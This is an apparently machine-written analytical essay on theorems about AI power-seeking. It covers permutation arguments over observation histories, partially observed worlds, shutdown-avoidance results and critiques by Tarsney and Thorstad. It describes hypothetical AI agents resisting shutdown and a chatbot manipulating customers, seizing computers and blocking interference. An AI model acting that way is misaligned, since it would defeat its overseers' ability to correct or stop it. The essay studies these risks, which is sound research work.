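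In the third case, the goal is a reward function on states, as in an MDP. The agent sees the time step and whether it is alive, and the last image is a terminal state. If it maximises its average reward, only the last image matters. Turner counts one final state after pixel 1 and 16 after pixel 2, one for each pattern of four black-and-white pixels. He concludes that at least 16/17 of the versions of each reward function favour survival.

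This count is too high under the example's rules. The agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, so after 50 flips the number of black pixels has the same parity as it had at the start. Only 8 of the 16 patterns meet this condition, which makes the share 8/9. 16/17 would be right if the agent could also leave the image unchanged for a step.

| Utility depends on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of versions favouring pixel 2 |
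|---|---|---|---|
| Observation history | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |

The agent has the same abilities in all three rows, but the goals differ in how many of its possible futures they distinguish. A reward function on states scores a history by the discounted sum or average of its images' rewards, so it cannot single out one sequence of images as a utility function on histories can. Turner suggests that, for an idealised optimal agent, a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a random reward function.

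### Reversible worlds and partly covered cameras

Turner says that if the agent sees the whole state of a world whose laws are reversible, the situation is basically the same as in the second row of the table. The present state of such a world retains a trace of everything that led to it, including each of the agent's actions, so two different sequences of actions never end in the same state. A utility function over what the agent sees can then distinguish every sequence of actions, and the tree is regular again.

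"Reversible" has to mean that the state records the past, which requires more than being able to undo each action. The agent can undo any pixel flip by flipping the same pixel again, but the image doesn't record the order of the flips, since flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as the reverse order.

If the agent doesn't see the full state, reversibility no longer guarantees that the tendency disappears. In a small example (not Turner's), an agent presses a key twice, choosing left or right each time. The first press takes it to a cellar (left) or a kitchen (right). In the cellar, the second press pushes some dust to the left or right. In the kitchen, it turns a lamp red or green. Neither the dust nor the lamp changes afterwards, so the final state reveals both presses.

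An agent that sees everything has two possible histories after each first press, so each room is the better choice under half of the versions of any utility function with distinct values. If the cellar is too dark for the camera, its two histories merge into one black image while the kitchen still has two, so the kitchen is the better choice under two thirds of the versions. If instead only the kitchen picture is blank, the cellar is the better choice under two thirds. If the camera sees nothing anywhere, only one history remains, and the agent is indifferent whatever its goal.

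Covering the camera therefore creates a tendency in this world but weakens the one in the four-pixel world. If the webcam there shows only pixel 2, each later choice either flips the visible pixel or doesn't, and the number of histories after pixel 2 falls from 4⁴⁹ to 2⁴⁹. This still leaves an overwhelming majority for survival, which disappears when the camera is fully covered.

The agent is never uncertain in these examples, because it remembers its key presses and knows the rules, so it knows where the dust lies without seeing it. In the room with two unmarked doors, hiding the state left the agent with the same goals but less ability to achieve them. Here, hiding the state leaves the agent's abilities unchanged but reduces the number of goals it could have. If its goals were about the dust and the lamp themselves, neither the camera nor the darkness of the cellar would matter, and the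 two sides would be equal.

### When the observations are random

Turner notes that the theorems always apply in this setting if the observations are deterministic. Every plan then leads to a single history with certainty, and any such history can be swapped with any other.

This can fail when observations are random. A commenter on the post gave an example in which one first action leads to a light in one of two colours, chosen at random, and the other to a light in one of three. Relabelling histories cannot turn a lottery with probabilities of one half into one with probabilities of one third. Turner agreed that the random case requires the two sets of lotteries to match, and said that a theorem without this condition would "prove way too much".

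A made-up case shows that the missing condition can reverse the result. Suppose that after pixel 1 the camera freezes on one image. After pixel 2 the agent can press one of two switches. The first turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, and the second turns on a blue or a yellow one. There are five possible histories, and survival offers two options against one. Give the histories utilities of 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0 in some order:

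- If the frozen image has 10 or 9, dying is always better, because the best average a switch can offer is 8 in the first case and 8.5 in the second.
- If the frozen image has 7, surviving is better only when 10 and 9 are behind the same switch, which happens in a third of the orders.
- If the frozen image has 0, surviving is always better.

Of the 120 orders, 64 favour dying and 56 favour surviving. With a utility function that instead gives 1 to one history and 0 to the rest, four fifths of the versions favour surviving. If each switch always turned on one particular light, at least two thirds of the versions of every utility function would favour surviving, counting ties. With random lights, whether most versions favour dying or surviving depends on the utility function.

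The agent would face exactly the same lotteries if someone tossed the coins for the lights before the start and hid the results, which would make the world deterministic with a hidden state. Uncertainty about a hidden state matters to this agent only if it makes the agent unsure what it will see, in which case the observations are random from the agent's point of view. So the webcam argument is complete for agents that don't see the whole state but can predict everything they will see. For other agents, one has to check whether the lotteries match, as the permutation theorem for lotteries requires.

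### Which utility functions count

The argument also assumes that any utility function over histories is possible, and it gives each permuted version equal weight. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 100 × 100 pixels, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable histories of 50 steps. Almost every version assigns utilities to these histories without any pattern, so nobody could write it down.

One commenter on the post suggested that the result would largely survive under a simplicity prior, which makes a goal less probable the longer its shortest description is. The commenter reasoned that adding a short instruction to permute a goal that favours dying could turn it into many goals that favour living. Another commenter replied that the instruction has to specify which permutation to use. Picking out one of N versions takes about log₂ N extra bits, and each bit halves the probability, so each version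 is only about 1/N as probable as the original.

In the large webcam example, log₂ N is about 651, so the 10¹⁹⁶ versions that favour living have, in total, about the same weight as the single version that favours dying. They may have less, because the instruction also has to describe the environment. The first commenter withdrew the claim but still expected something similar to hold in practice. That expectation may be right, since the calculation only removes the guarantee of a majority and doesn't show that simple goals favour dying. An argument that they favour living would need facts about which goals are simple, which the count of histories doesn't provide.

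Turner thought that a simplicity prior would not create a tendency when utility can depend on actions. A utility function has a short description if it gives 1 when the agent takes a particular action at a particular time and 0 otherwise, whichever action it rewards.

### Who decides what the agent observes

Turner points out that an action-observation history becomes an ordinary observation history if each observation includes the agent's previous action. In the webcam world, one could caption each image with the last pixel the agent chose, and continue doing so after the agent dies. The caption gives the agent no new control over the pixels, but the share of versions that favour survival drops from nearly all to one half because a goal can now depend on the caption.

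This raises the question of whether a measure of power describes the agent's situation or only how the modeller represents it. Critics asked Turner the same question about MDPs. One, whom he quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, imagined a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the graph of states becomes a regular tree and every state has the same POWER.

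Turner replied that the modeller has no such freedom, because the agent's input and output encodings, together with the dynamics of the task, fix the model. In Pac-Man, the claim that the "game over" screen after a collision with the red ghost is really five googolplex different terminal states can be checked against the encoding, and it is false. If it were true, a reward function could distinguish between those states, and most optimal policies would run into the ghost. He thinks the same holds for POMDPs, where one would check which observations the agent receives and how probable each one is.

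Another critic answered that this only moves the choice to the person who designs the encoding, and that a POMDP gives the designer more freedom because the designer also chooses the observations. A designer who gave Pac-Man only three states, one for the start, one for the ghost and one for living happily ever after, would remove the advantage of survival. Turner accepted that different designs give different models. He was making a claim about prediction, that the modeller has nothing left to decide once given the dynamics and one's beliefs about which architecture people will build and which reward functions it will have.

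The critic who came up with the blog example also proposed a chatbot that sells things to customers. Its state is all the text that the customer and the chatbot have written, including anything the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If each state's reward is independent and random, POWER is the same in every state. The critic argued that a capable enough chatbot might still manipulate a customer, take over computers and stop people from interfering in order to increase the payments it receives.

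Turner agreed that POWER would be constant, but did not see this as a problem. In a world of only text, nothing the chatbot writes expands or restricts what it can write next, so most goals favour no particular kind of message. If the model includes computers, money and the possibility of being shut down, the tree is no longer regular and POWER differs between states. The critic then supposed that the state included every atom of an Earth-like world and that no one could stop the chatbot's messages from appearing there. Turner replied that a particular goal, such as maximising payments, might well lead the chatbot to take over computers, but that "instrumentally convergent" refers to what most goals favour.

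By this point Turner and the critic were disagreeing about which goals to count. If we choose random goals for the webcam agent before adding the caption and keep them afterwards, none of them refers to the caption and nearly all still favour survival. The tendency disappears only if we choose new random goals that can refer to the caption. Turner made the same point about adding a log of the agent's actions to an MDP. The critic found it implausible that a log with no effect on anything could stop the instrumental convergence thesis from applying, and argued for weighting goals by how likely an AI system is to have them.

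Turner's answer shows that a particular agent's encoding is a matter of fact, but the encoding determines only which goals are possible. A system that receives captioned images might have goals that never depend on the captions. A count over all possible goals is therefore weak evidence about what a real agent will do, particularly when a small change to the camera can change the result from nearly all goals to half of them.

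### Turner's later verdict

The webcam argument comes from the post that Turner called practically irrelevant to alignment in May 2023. One of his reasons is that the post conflates reward with utility. A utility function ranks outcomes for an agent that already has preferences, whereas reward in training only adjusts a network. Counting the reward functions for which survival is optimal therefore doesn't tell us how many training runs would produce a network that tries to survive. He also objects that real policies are not optimal, and he expects the post to harm the intuitions of alignment researchers who don't yet understand the point about reward.

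The objection about reward is strongest where the webcam argument gives its largest numbers. Nobody trains an agent by assigning a separate utility to each of 10¹⁹⁶ image sequences, so the figure of 10¹⁹⁶ to one doesn't correspond to anything in actual training. The argument is still relevant to an agent that plans well and has preferences over what it will observe, however it acquired those preferences, but they would presumably have some pattern.

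Turner's note refers readers to work that does not assume optimal behaviour. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli studied decision rules ranging from optimal to random, including rules that learn by interacting with an environment. Many of these are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a rule's parameters, such as its goal, can redirect its choices to a different set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power.

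## An agent that sees nothing: a permutation theorem applied to a nine-state POMDP

The webcam argument doesn't cover an agent that cannot predict what it will see. For such an agent, one has to check whether the lotteries behind the two actions match. The check relies on Theorem A.13, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem concerns sets of lotteries, however an agent comes to have them, so it covers agents that can't see the whole state as well as agents that see everything. An unsigned research note applies it to a POMDP in which the agent always receives the same observation, which works because the probabilities on the two sides match. In the room with two unmarked doors they don't match, and the majority for the side with more options can disappear.

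### The theorem

Suppose there are d possible outcomes. A lottery x and a utility function u are then lists of d numbers, and x·u is the expected utility, as before. The menu C contains every lottery the agent can bring about. A and B are parts of the menu, for example the lotteries still available after one first action and those still available after another. A decision rule picks one lottery from the menu, and p(X | u) is the probability that it picks a lottery in X when the utility function is u.

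The theorem covers every rule that depends on the lotteries only through their expected utilities. Examples include maximising expected utility, picking the worst lottery, picking at random among all lotteries above some threshold ("satisficing"), and picking each lottery with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility ("Boltzmann rationality"). The theorem does not cover "always die", because that rule depends on which outcome is death and not on the utility of death.

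B contains n copies of A if there are n relabellings of the outcomes, φ₁ to φₙ, each of which undoes itself when applied twice, such that φᵢ turns A into a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves the other copies as they were. The theorem also requires that each relabelling leave the whole menu unchanged, so φᵢ·C = C. Then, in the orbit of every utility function,

#{u′ : p(B | u′) > p(A | u′)} ≥ n × #{u′ : p(A | u′) > p(B | u′)}

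where # counts the members u′ of the orbit that satisfy the inequality. With two copies, at least twice as many permutations favour B as favour A.

The proof rests on the fact that relabelling the lotteries and the utilities in the same way changes no expected utility, so it doesn't change the rule's choice probabilities either. Suppose u favours A. If we permute the utilities with φᵢ, the copy Bᵢ has the expected utilities that A had before, and A has those that Bᵢ had. Since Bᵢ is part of B,

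p(B | φᵢu) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢu)

and the permuted utility function favours B. Each utility function that favours A therefore yields n that favour B.

It remains to show that none of these is counted twice. Suppose two utility functions u and w both favour A, and φ₁u and φ₂w are the same function. The copy B₂ has the same probability under φ₁u as under u, because φ₁ leaves B₂ alone. Under φ₂w, B₂ has the probability that A had under w. So p(A | w) = p(B₂ | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u). Exchanging the roles of u and w gives p(A | u) < p(A | w), a contradiction.

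In the earlier example with death, cherry and apple worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, survival contains two copies of death if only the final outcome counts, so the maximiser's four orders out of six are the minimum the theorem allows. An agent that picks the worst outcome also survives in four, since death is worst in only two of the six. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 (temperature sets how random its choices are) picks the outcome worth 10 with probability 0.993, so it nearly always survives in four orders and nearly always dies in two. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks evenly between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives if death is worth 0 and otherwise dies half the time, so two orders favour survival and four are ties. According to a caption in the paper, all four agents have a strict two-thirds majority, but the paper's own numbers for the satisficer show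 these ties. The theorem still holds, because no order favours death.

### Retargetable rules

Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable from A to B if, whenever its parameters make it favour A, n permutations of those parameters make it favour B, and no two of the permuted settings are the same. They prove that this property is enough for the n-to-one majority. Theorem A.13 is the special case in which the parameters are utilities and the copies supply the permutations. The parameters could also be the rewards a programmer gives to a training algorithm, in which case the rule is whatever the trained agent does.

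Their closest example to a hidden state is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which shows one room of a temple at a time. They let reward depend only on the screen at step 1,000, whatever the underlying state of the game. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room. For a perfect planner, the majority for leaving is therefore at least the number of screens possible after leaving divided by the number possible after staying, rounded down. The game is deterministic, so the lotteries match automatically, as they did for the webcam.

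The result for learning agents depends on how well they explore. Agents trained with DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, don't get out of the first room, so permuting the rewards can't redirect them to the rest of the temple. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better, to be retargetable, but argue this informally. An agent that never learns how to reach its options shows no tendency to keep them, though this is again ignorance of how the world works, not of the present state.

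### Nine states and one observation

The research note's author knew Theorem A.13 from an unpublished draft by Turner. The note's POMDP has a start state ☆, two intermediate states s₁ and s₂, and six terminal states, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃ and y₃. At each step the agent goes left or right, and there is only one possible observation, so its observations give it no information.

The transitions below are inferred from the names and order of the states, so they may differ from the note's. The probabilities are invented. From ☆, left leads to s₁ and right leads to s₂. At s₁, left leads to x₁ or y₁ and right leads to x₂ or y₂. At s₂, both actions lead to x₃ or y₃. In each pair, x has a probability of 0.7 and y has 0.3.

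The agent cannot see which terminal state it has reached, but it knows the rules and remembers its own actions. In Bayes' rule, the factor for the observation is the same in every state and cancels, which leaves

b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Given a belief and an action, this formula determines the next belief exactly, even if the next state is random. For example, the random transition from s₁ to x₁ or y₁ becomes a fixed move from certainty of s₁ to the belief "x₁ with probability 0.7, y₁ with probability 0.3". There are infinitely many beliefs over nine states, but the agent can only hold six of them: certainty of ☆, s₁ or s₂, and one final mixture for each plan.

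| Plan | Final belief |
|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.7 on x₁, 0.3 on y₁ |
| Left, then right | 0.7 on x₂, 0.3 on y₂ |
| Right, then either | 0.7 on x₃, 0.3 on y₃ |

Each final belief is a lottery over the nine states, written as a list of nine probabilities. Its expected utility comes from the rewards of those states, so the orbit contains only goals about the world and none that reward the agent for being unsure.

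Suppose that only the final state counts, as it does for an agent that maximises average reward. Swapping x₁ with x₃ and y₁ with y₃ turns the lottery for "right" into the one for "left, then left", and leaves "left, then right" unchanged. Swapping x₂ with x₃ and y₂ with y₃ instead turns the lottery for "right" into the one for "left, then right", and leaves "left, then left" unchanged. Neither swap changes the menu of lotteries, so the theorem's conditions all hold, and at least twice as many permutations favour going left as favour going right.

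The note, however, has a discount rate between 0 and 1, so in the reconstructed world part of the agent's discounted time goes to s₁ or s₂. A relabelling that turns "right" into "left, then left" must therefore also swap s₁ with s₂. That swap turns "left, then right" into a path through s₂ to x₂ or y₂, which no plan produces. Because the relabelling changes the set of available options, the theorem doesn't apply as stated. For a maximiser, pairing each goal with its swapped version still shows that at least as many permutations favour left as right. But the two-to-one majority is no longer guaranteed, and for a very impatient agent the split is even, because the rewards of s₁ and s₂ determine its choice.

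The symmetry also depends on the probabilities. If going right led to x₃ for certain, the agent would choose between one sure outcome and two random ones. This is the same problem as the webcam agent's choice between a frozen image and two random lights, where the majority could favor either option.

Blindness doesn't limit this agent, since nothing random happens until after its last choice. An agent that saw every state would have the same three lotteries. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides between x and y before the agent reaches s₁ or s₂, and that a sighted agent sees the coin on arrival. At s₁ it can then choose between x₁ and x₂ after heads and between y₁ and y₂ after tails, while at s₂ it still has no choice. If the six utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a sighted agent prefers left with probability 11/15, or about 73%, and a blind agent with probability two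 thirds. Hiding the coin makes the agent less likely to prefer the side with more options here, but it still prefers that side more often than not because it is equally uncertain on both sides.

### Counting permutations in the two-door room

In the two-door room, leaving gives the lottery (1, 0, 0) over the outcomes A, B and C. If the agent enters and gets a hint of accuracy q = 3/4, following the hint to B gives (0, 3/4, 1/4), doing the opposite gives (0, 1/4, 3/4), and ignoring it gives (0, 1/2, 1/2).

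No relabelling can turn a probability of 1 into probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so the lotteries after "enter" contain no copy of the one after "leave", and the theorem does not apply. Counting by hand shows that its conclusion is also false here.

Let the utilities be 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If A has utility 10, the agent leaves. If A has 9, entering is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so the agent also leaves. It enters only if A has 0, so it leaves under four of the six permutations. If the utilities are 10, 1 and 0, the agent still leaves when A has 10, but when A has 1 it enters, because entering is still worth 7.5. It now enters under four of the six permutations.

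| Utilities, in any order | Marked doors (q = 1) | Hint with q = 3/4 | No hint (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 4 of 6 enter | 2 of 6 enter | 2 of 6 enter |
| 10, 6, 0 | 4 of 6 enter | 4 of 6 enter | 2 of 6 enter |
| 10, 1, 0 | 4 of 6 enter | 4 of 6 enter | 4 of 6 enter |

With marked doors, an agent that enters is certain to get whichever of B and C it prefers. It leaves only if A is its favourite, so for any three distinct utilities, entering is better in four of the six permutations. With a hint, the better choice can change only in the permutations where A has the middle utility. Let m be the position of the middle utility between the lowest (0) and the highest (1). In those permutations, entering is better exactly when m is below q.

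For every accuracy q below 1, there are therefore goals whose orbits favour leaving, namely those with m above q. These goals are rare if the hint is good. For three independent uniform draws, m is uniform between 0 and 1, so four of the six permutations favour entering in a share q of orbits, and two do in the rest. The average share of permutations that favour entering is (1 + q)/3, or 7/12 at q = 3/4, as in the earlier calculation. Hiding which door is which removes a guarantee that held for every goal with distinct utilities, but most goals drawn from this distribution still favour entering.

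The symmetry breaks because entering is uncertain and leaving isn't. Suppose leaving also leads to a coin toss, between two new outcomes D and E. An agent that enters and ignores the hint faces an even lottery over B and C, which is a relabelled version of the coin toss outside. For a maximiser, at least half of all permutations then favour entering or make the two options equally good. With utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, entering is better in 20 of the 24 orders. With 10, 9, 8 and 0, it is better in exactly half.

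Restricting the goals can also restore a majority. If we consider only utility functions with m below q, every agent that leaves has A as its favourite. Swapping A's utility with either B's or C's makes it enter. Maximising is then retargetable in two ways, and two thirds of each orbit favour entering, although no lottery has a copy. Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows such restrictions, but requiring m to be below q assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorems were meant to avoid such assumptions.

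### Is there a general theorem for POMDPs?

A POMDP with finitely many states, observations and steps gives the agent a finite set of lotteries to choose from, so Theorem A.13 applies whenever the copies it requires exist. In a fully observed, deterministic world, one can often find these copies by looking at the graph of states. A general theorem for POMDPs would have to give conditions on the transition and observation probabilities that guarantee that such copies exist.

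One such condition is that the world behind one action contains an exact duplicate of the world behind the other, with the same starting belief and the same transition and observation probabilities. Every plan in the original then has a counterpart in the duplicate, with a relabelled lottery, and for a maximiser at least as many goals favour the larger world as the smaller one. A duplicate in which the agent sees more also works, since the agent can ignore the extra observations. If the agent sees less in the duplicate, some plans may have no counterpart, as happened when three shuffled doors gave less POWER than two labelled ones.

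Turner and Tadepalli write that they "currently do not see how to apply" their result to infinite-state POMDPs. A likely obstacle is that orbits can then be infinite, so "twice as many" has no clear meaning. This limit concerns only the number of hidden states. The theorem still applies to the nine-state world, which has infinitely many beliefs, because every belief is a list of nine numbers.

Searches up to October 2026 found no later theorem that orders actions by their options in a general POMDP, though one may exist. Cifuentes showed that the neighbouring result on world models carries over to partial observability, but his proof uses only the success probabilities of optimal policies and needs no symmetry. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, worked with a finite MDP, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial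 agents* (2024) also stays close to the MDP framework. *The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 preprint, summarises the settings where power-seeking has been proved or measured: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals that fit the training rewards, and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds.

The closest result about hidden states is a proposition in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). Its proof turns the POMDP into a belief MDP and compares actions at a given belief. Switching off gives zero reward from then on, so the optimal value after shutdown is 0 at every belief, and an agent that expects a positive total reward from carrying on will resist shutdown. The proof uses only the rewards that follow a shutdown, so it also works in environments whose behaviour depends on the entire history, with the history in place of the belief.

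This result covers a hidden state without any symmetry because it makes an assumption about the rewards. If continuing is better than shutdown in every state the agent considers possible, it doesn't matter which state is the true one. If the signs are reversed, so is the conclusion. *Quantifying stability* gives an earlier example where every reward is negative except a zero at the shutdown state, so an optimal agent that knows its environment shuts down as soon as it can. The proposition therefore applies to particular goals, not most goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) also shows, in a game model, that private information can lead an AI to avoid shutdown even when it and a rational human have the same payoffs.

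### Tarsney: some options have no ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studied finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. The two-door room can be written as such a tree if chance first produces the hint and then, after the agent picks a door, determines what is behind it. The same method turns any POMDP with finitely many steps and observations into a tree.

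Tarsney treats an agent's utility function as random. He assumes only that its distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives probability zero to complete indifference. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and some more. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Free information never removes a lottery, so seeking it counts as seeking power in this sense.

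Few real choices satisfy this definition, so he also considers sets that contain a relabelled version of another set, much like Turner's copies. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not necessarily more likely. In his example, one action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first action's lottery into the first of these two. The second appeals only to agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would choose the second action anyway, so the split stays even.

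Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With three outcomes, his proof compares a position in which the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two at 1/2 each, with one in which it can raise one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An "easy to please" agent, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and 4/5 from raising a good one. A "hard to please" agent, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 1/2 from eliminating a bad outcome and 3/5 from raising the good one. A distribution can satisfy all of Tarsney's assumptions while nearly all its agents are of either type, so the assumptions don't determine which position most agents prefer.

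The two rows of the room's count that disagree at q = 3/4 follow the same pattern. Agents with utilities near 10, 9 and 0 are easy to please and mainly want to avoid the 0, so most of them leave, while agents with utilities near 10, 1 and 0 are hard to please and take the gamble. When the doors are marked, most agents of both types make the same choice, so the disagreement, which no ranking can settle, comes from the agents' ignorance about the doors.

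One reply is to fix a distribution over utilities. POWER under independent uniform utilities ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney grants that one could calculate the exact probability of each choice in the same way. However, the distribution is hard to justify. Tarsney also says that exact numbers may not matter in discussions of catastrophic risk, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent tends to seek power would be worrying enough.

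His better reply is about "absolute power", the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position gives higher expected utility to any agent, whether easy or hard to please, and positions close to it are nearly as good. The ranking problem therefore matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than for one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it wants.

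A hidden state makes absolute power harder to get, because an agent that doesn't know which door leads where cannot guarantee an outcome, but this hardly matters if the agent has a good enough signal. Suppose the agent can pick any of three outcomes and gets its pick with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. The alternative is outcome A for certain, where A is neither its best nor its worst outcome. Let m be the utility of A on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The agent prefers the near-absolute power unless m is above about 0.99.

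Tarsney also claims that the probability of choosing a position changes continuously as its lotteries change, but this fails where ties are common. With perfect control, agents whose favourite is A are indifferent between the power and the sure thing. If half of them take the power, five sixths of all agents take it. At 98% reliability, the agents whose favourite is A prefer the sure thing, and the share of all agents who take the power drops to about two thirds.

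### Thorstad: from counting goals to predicting agents

Even where the copies exist, the count does not settle how real systems would behave. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an argument about catastrophic risk needs the very strong claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Showing that power would help them reach their goals is not enough. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. He makes three objections to the 2021 theorem and expects many of his points to carry over to its successors.

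His "premise shifting" objection is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and the step from there to taking resources from others rests only on a conjecture. An agent that wants to save whales also does well to stay in a position to save them. Tarsney agrees that power as he defines it need not come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends orders a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. He replies that where agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power is at least partly rivalrous. That makes conflict plausible in such cases, but it doesn't show that a typical goal would justify the most extreme means.

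Another objection is that designers could easily remove the threat by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If the cherry-and-apple world had a Dreamland of 20 states in place of death, the best of the 22 states would lie in Dreamland for 10 out of every 11 permutations, and a patient agent would go there. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem must either accept that this fix works or say that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents do.

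The best reply is to accept the second option and count again after merging states that the agent's goals are unlikely to distinguish. Dreamland then shrinks to one outcome, while the outside world still has many outcomes that people and their machines care about. If the agent's goals concern only its observations and every dream state looks the same, the states merge without an extra assumption, as the images did when the camera was covered. If its goals concern the hidden states, someone has to argue that those goals ignore the differences between dream states, a substantive claim that no permutation theorem establishes. This reply therefore keeps the counting argument but makes it less general.

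Thorstad's most serious objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, not on permuted versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it would be wrong to say that these values might easily have been swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks a superintelligent agent with decent training and some capacity for moral learning would be in a similar position.

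Krakovna and Kramar offer the most direct reply. They permute only among goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Those rewards don't determine what the agent would want in situations it has never met, and under their simplifying assumptions, most of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown when the choice first comes up. This answers the objection that the permuted goals could never have come about, but it doesn't show how likely each one is. Training methods may favour some compatible goals over others, as they do in Thorstad's old lady case.

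Their setting is a finite MDP, but their reply might be stronger if part of the state were hidden. If a designer scores only what a camera records, goals that differ only about what the camera can't see, such as the dust in the dark cellar, all fit the training equally well. That would leave more goals to count over, although nobody seems to have proved a theorem about which actions most of those goals favour.

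## Irreversible choices when information is still to come

The permutation theorems hold an agent's information fixed and count how many goals favour each action. Economists had already studied the reverse problem, in which a decision maker with one known objective expects to learn more before making a final choice. The problem arose from land use. A government must decide whether to dam a wild valley now or leave it alone, without knowing how much people will value the valley in thirty years. It can still build the dam later if it waits, but it can't get the valley back once the dam is built.

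Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed irreversible choices made while information is still to come, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the two papers established that there is a reason to delay an irreversible project if its future benefits are uncertain and the decision maker may learn about them, even when waiting has a cost. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing projects and projects whose benefits are proportional to their size.

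Henry called this the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher expressed it as an amount, which economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older "option value" that comes from risk aversion. Quasi-option value exists even for a decision maker who cares only about expected benefits.

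### Build now or wait

This example does not come from a published source. A firm can build a factory for one of two plug designs, X or Y, and can't convert it afterwards. A fair coin, already tossed, decides which design the market will adopt. The right factory earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The firm can build now, or pay a cost c to wait and build next year.

| What the firm learns about the coin | Build now | Wait | Waiting pays if |
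|---|---|---|---|
| Sees it now | 1 | 1 − c | never |
| Sees it next year | 1/2 | 1 − c | c is below 1/2 |
| Gets a signal of accuracy q next year | 1/2 | q − c | c is below q − 1/2 |
| Never learns anything | 1/2 | 1/2 − c | never |

The firm therefore gains from waiting only if it is ignorant now and expects to know more while it can still choose. Hiding the coin is not enough to make it keep its options open. In the last row the firm knows as little as possible, and it builds at once because next year's guess will be no better than this year's.

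Whether the firm should wait also depends on its present belief. Suppose it thinks X is right with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Building X now earns p on average, so waiting is better only if c is below q − p. At p = 0.8, a signal with q = 0.75 is worthless, because the firm would build X whatever the signal showed.

With an even coin, q = 3/4 and c = 0.1, a firm that ignores the coming signal expects 0.5 from building now and 0.4 from waiting, so it builds. The signal raises the expected earnings from waiting to 0.65, and this increase of 0.25 is the quasi-option value. If the firm subtracts it from the expected earnings of building now, it gets 0.25, which is 0.15 less than the 0.4 from waiting, so it waits.

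Traeger (2014) explains that quasi-option value, here 0.25, is the value of learning given that one has waited. The option value in Dixit and Pindyck's investment theory, here 0.15, is the net value of waiting when one will learn. The signal is also worth only 0.15 to the firm, since without it the firm would have built at once and earned 0.5. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that quasi-option value and the overall value of information are distinct, although one bounds the other.

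### Why better information favours the open choice

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considers an agent that can either commit completely or stay open, and proves that if staying open is best with a poor signal, it is still best with a more informative one. An agent that commits has nothing left to decide, so later information can't change its expected payoff. An agent that stays open chooses after the signal arrives, and the value of that choice is convex in its belief, so a more informative signal can't lower its expected value.

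"More informative" here follows the statistician David Blackwell's definition. One signal is more informative than another if every decision maker does at least as well with it, whatever the payoffs. For example, a signal that is right 85% of the time is more informative than one that is right 75% of the time, because reversing one in seven of the first signal's readings at random makes it equivalent to the second.

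Epstein's main theorem covers choices that are a matter of degree. Let x be the first-period choice, b the agent's belief when it makes its second choice, and J(x, b) the best expected payoff from then on. The slope of J in x is the value of having chosen slightly more x. If that slope is convex in b, the prospect of better information never lowers the best x, and if it is concave, the prospect never raises it. If it is neither, the best x can move in either direction.

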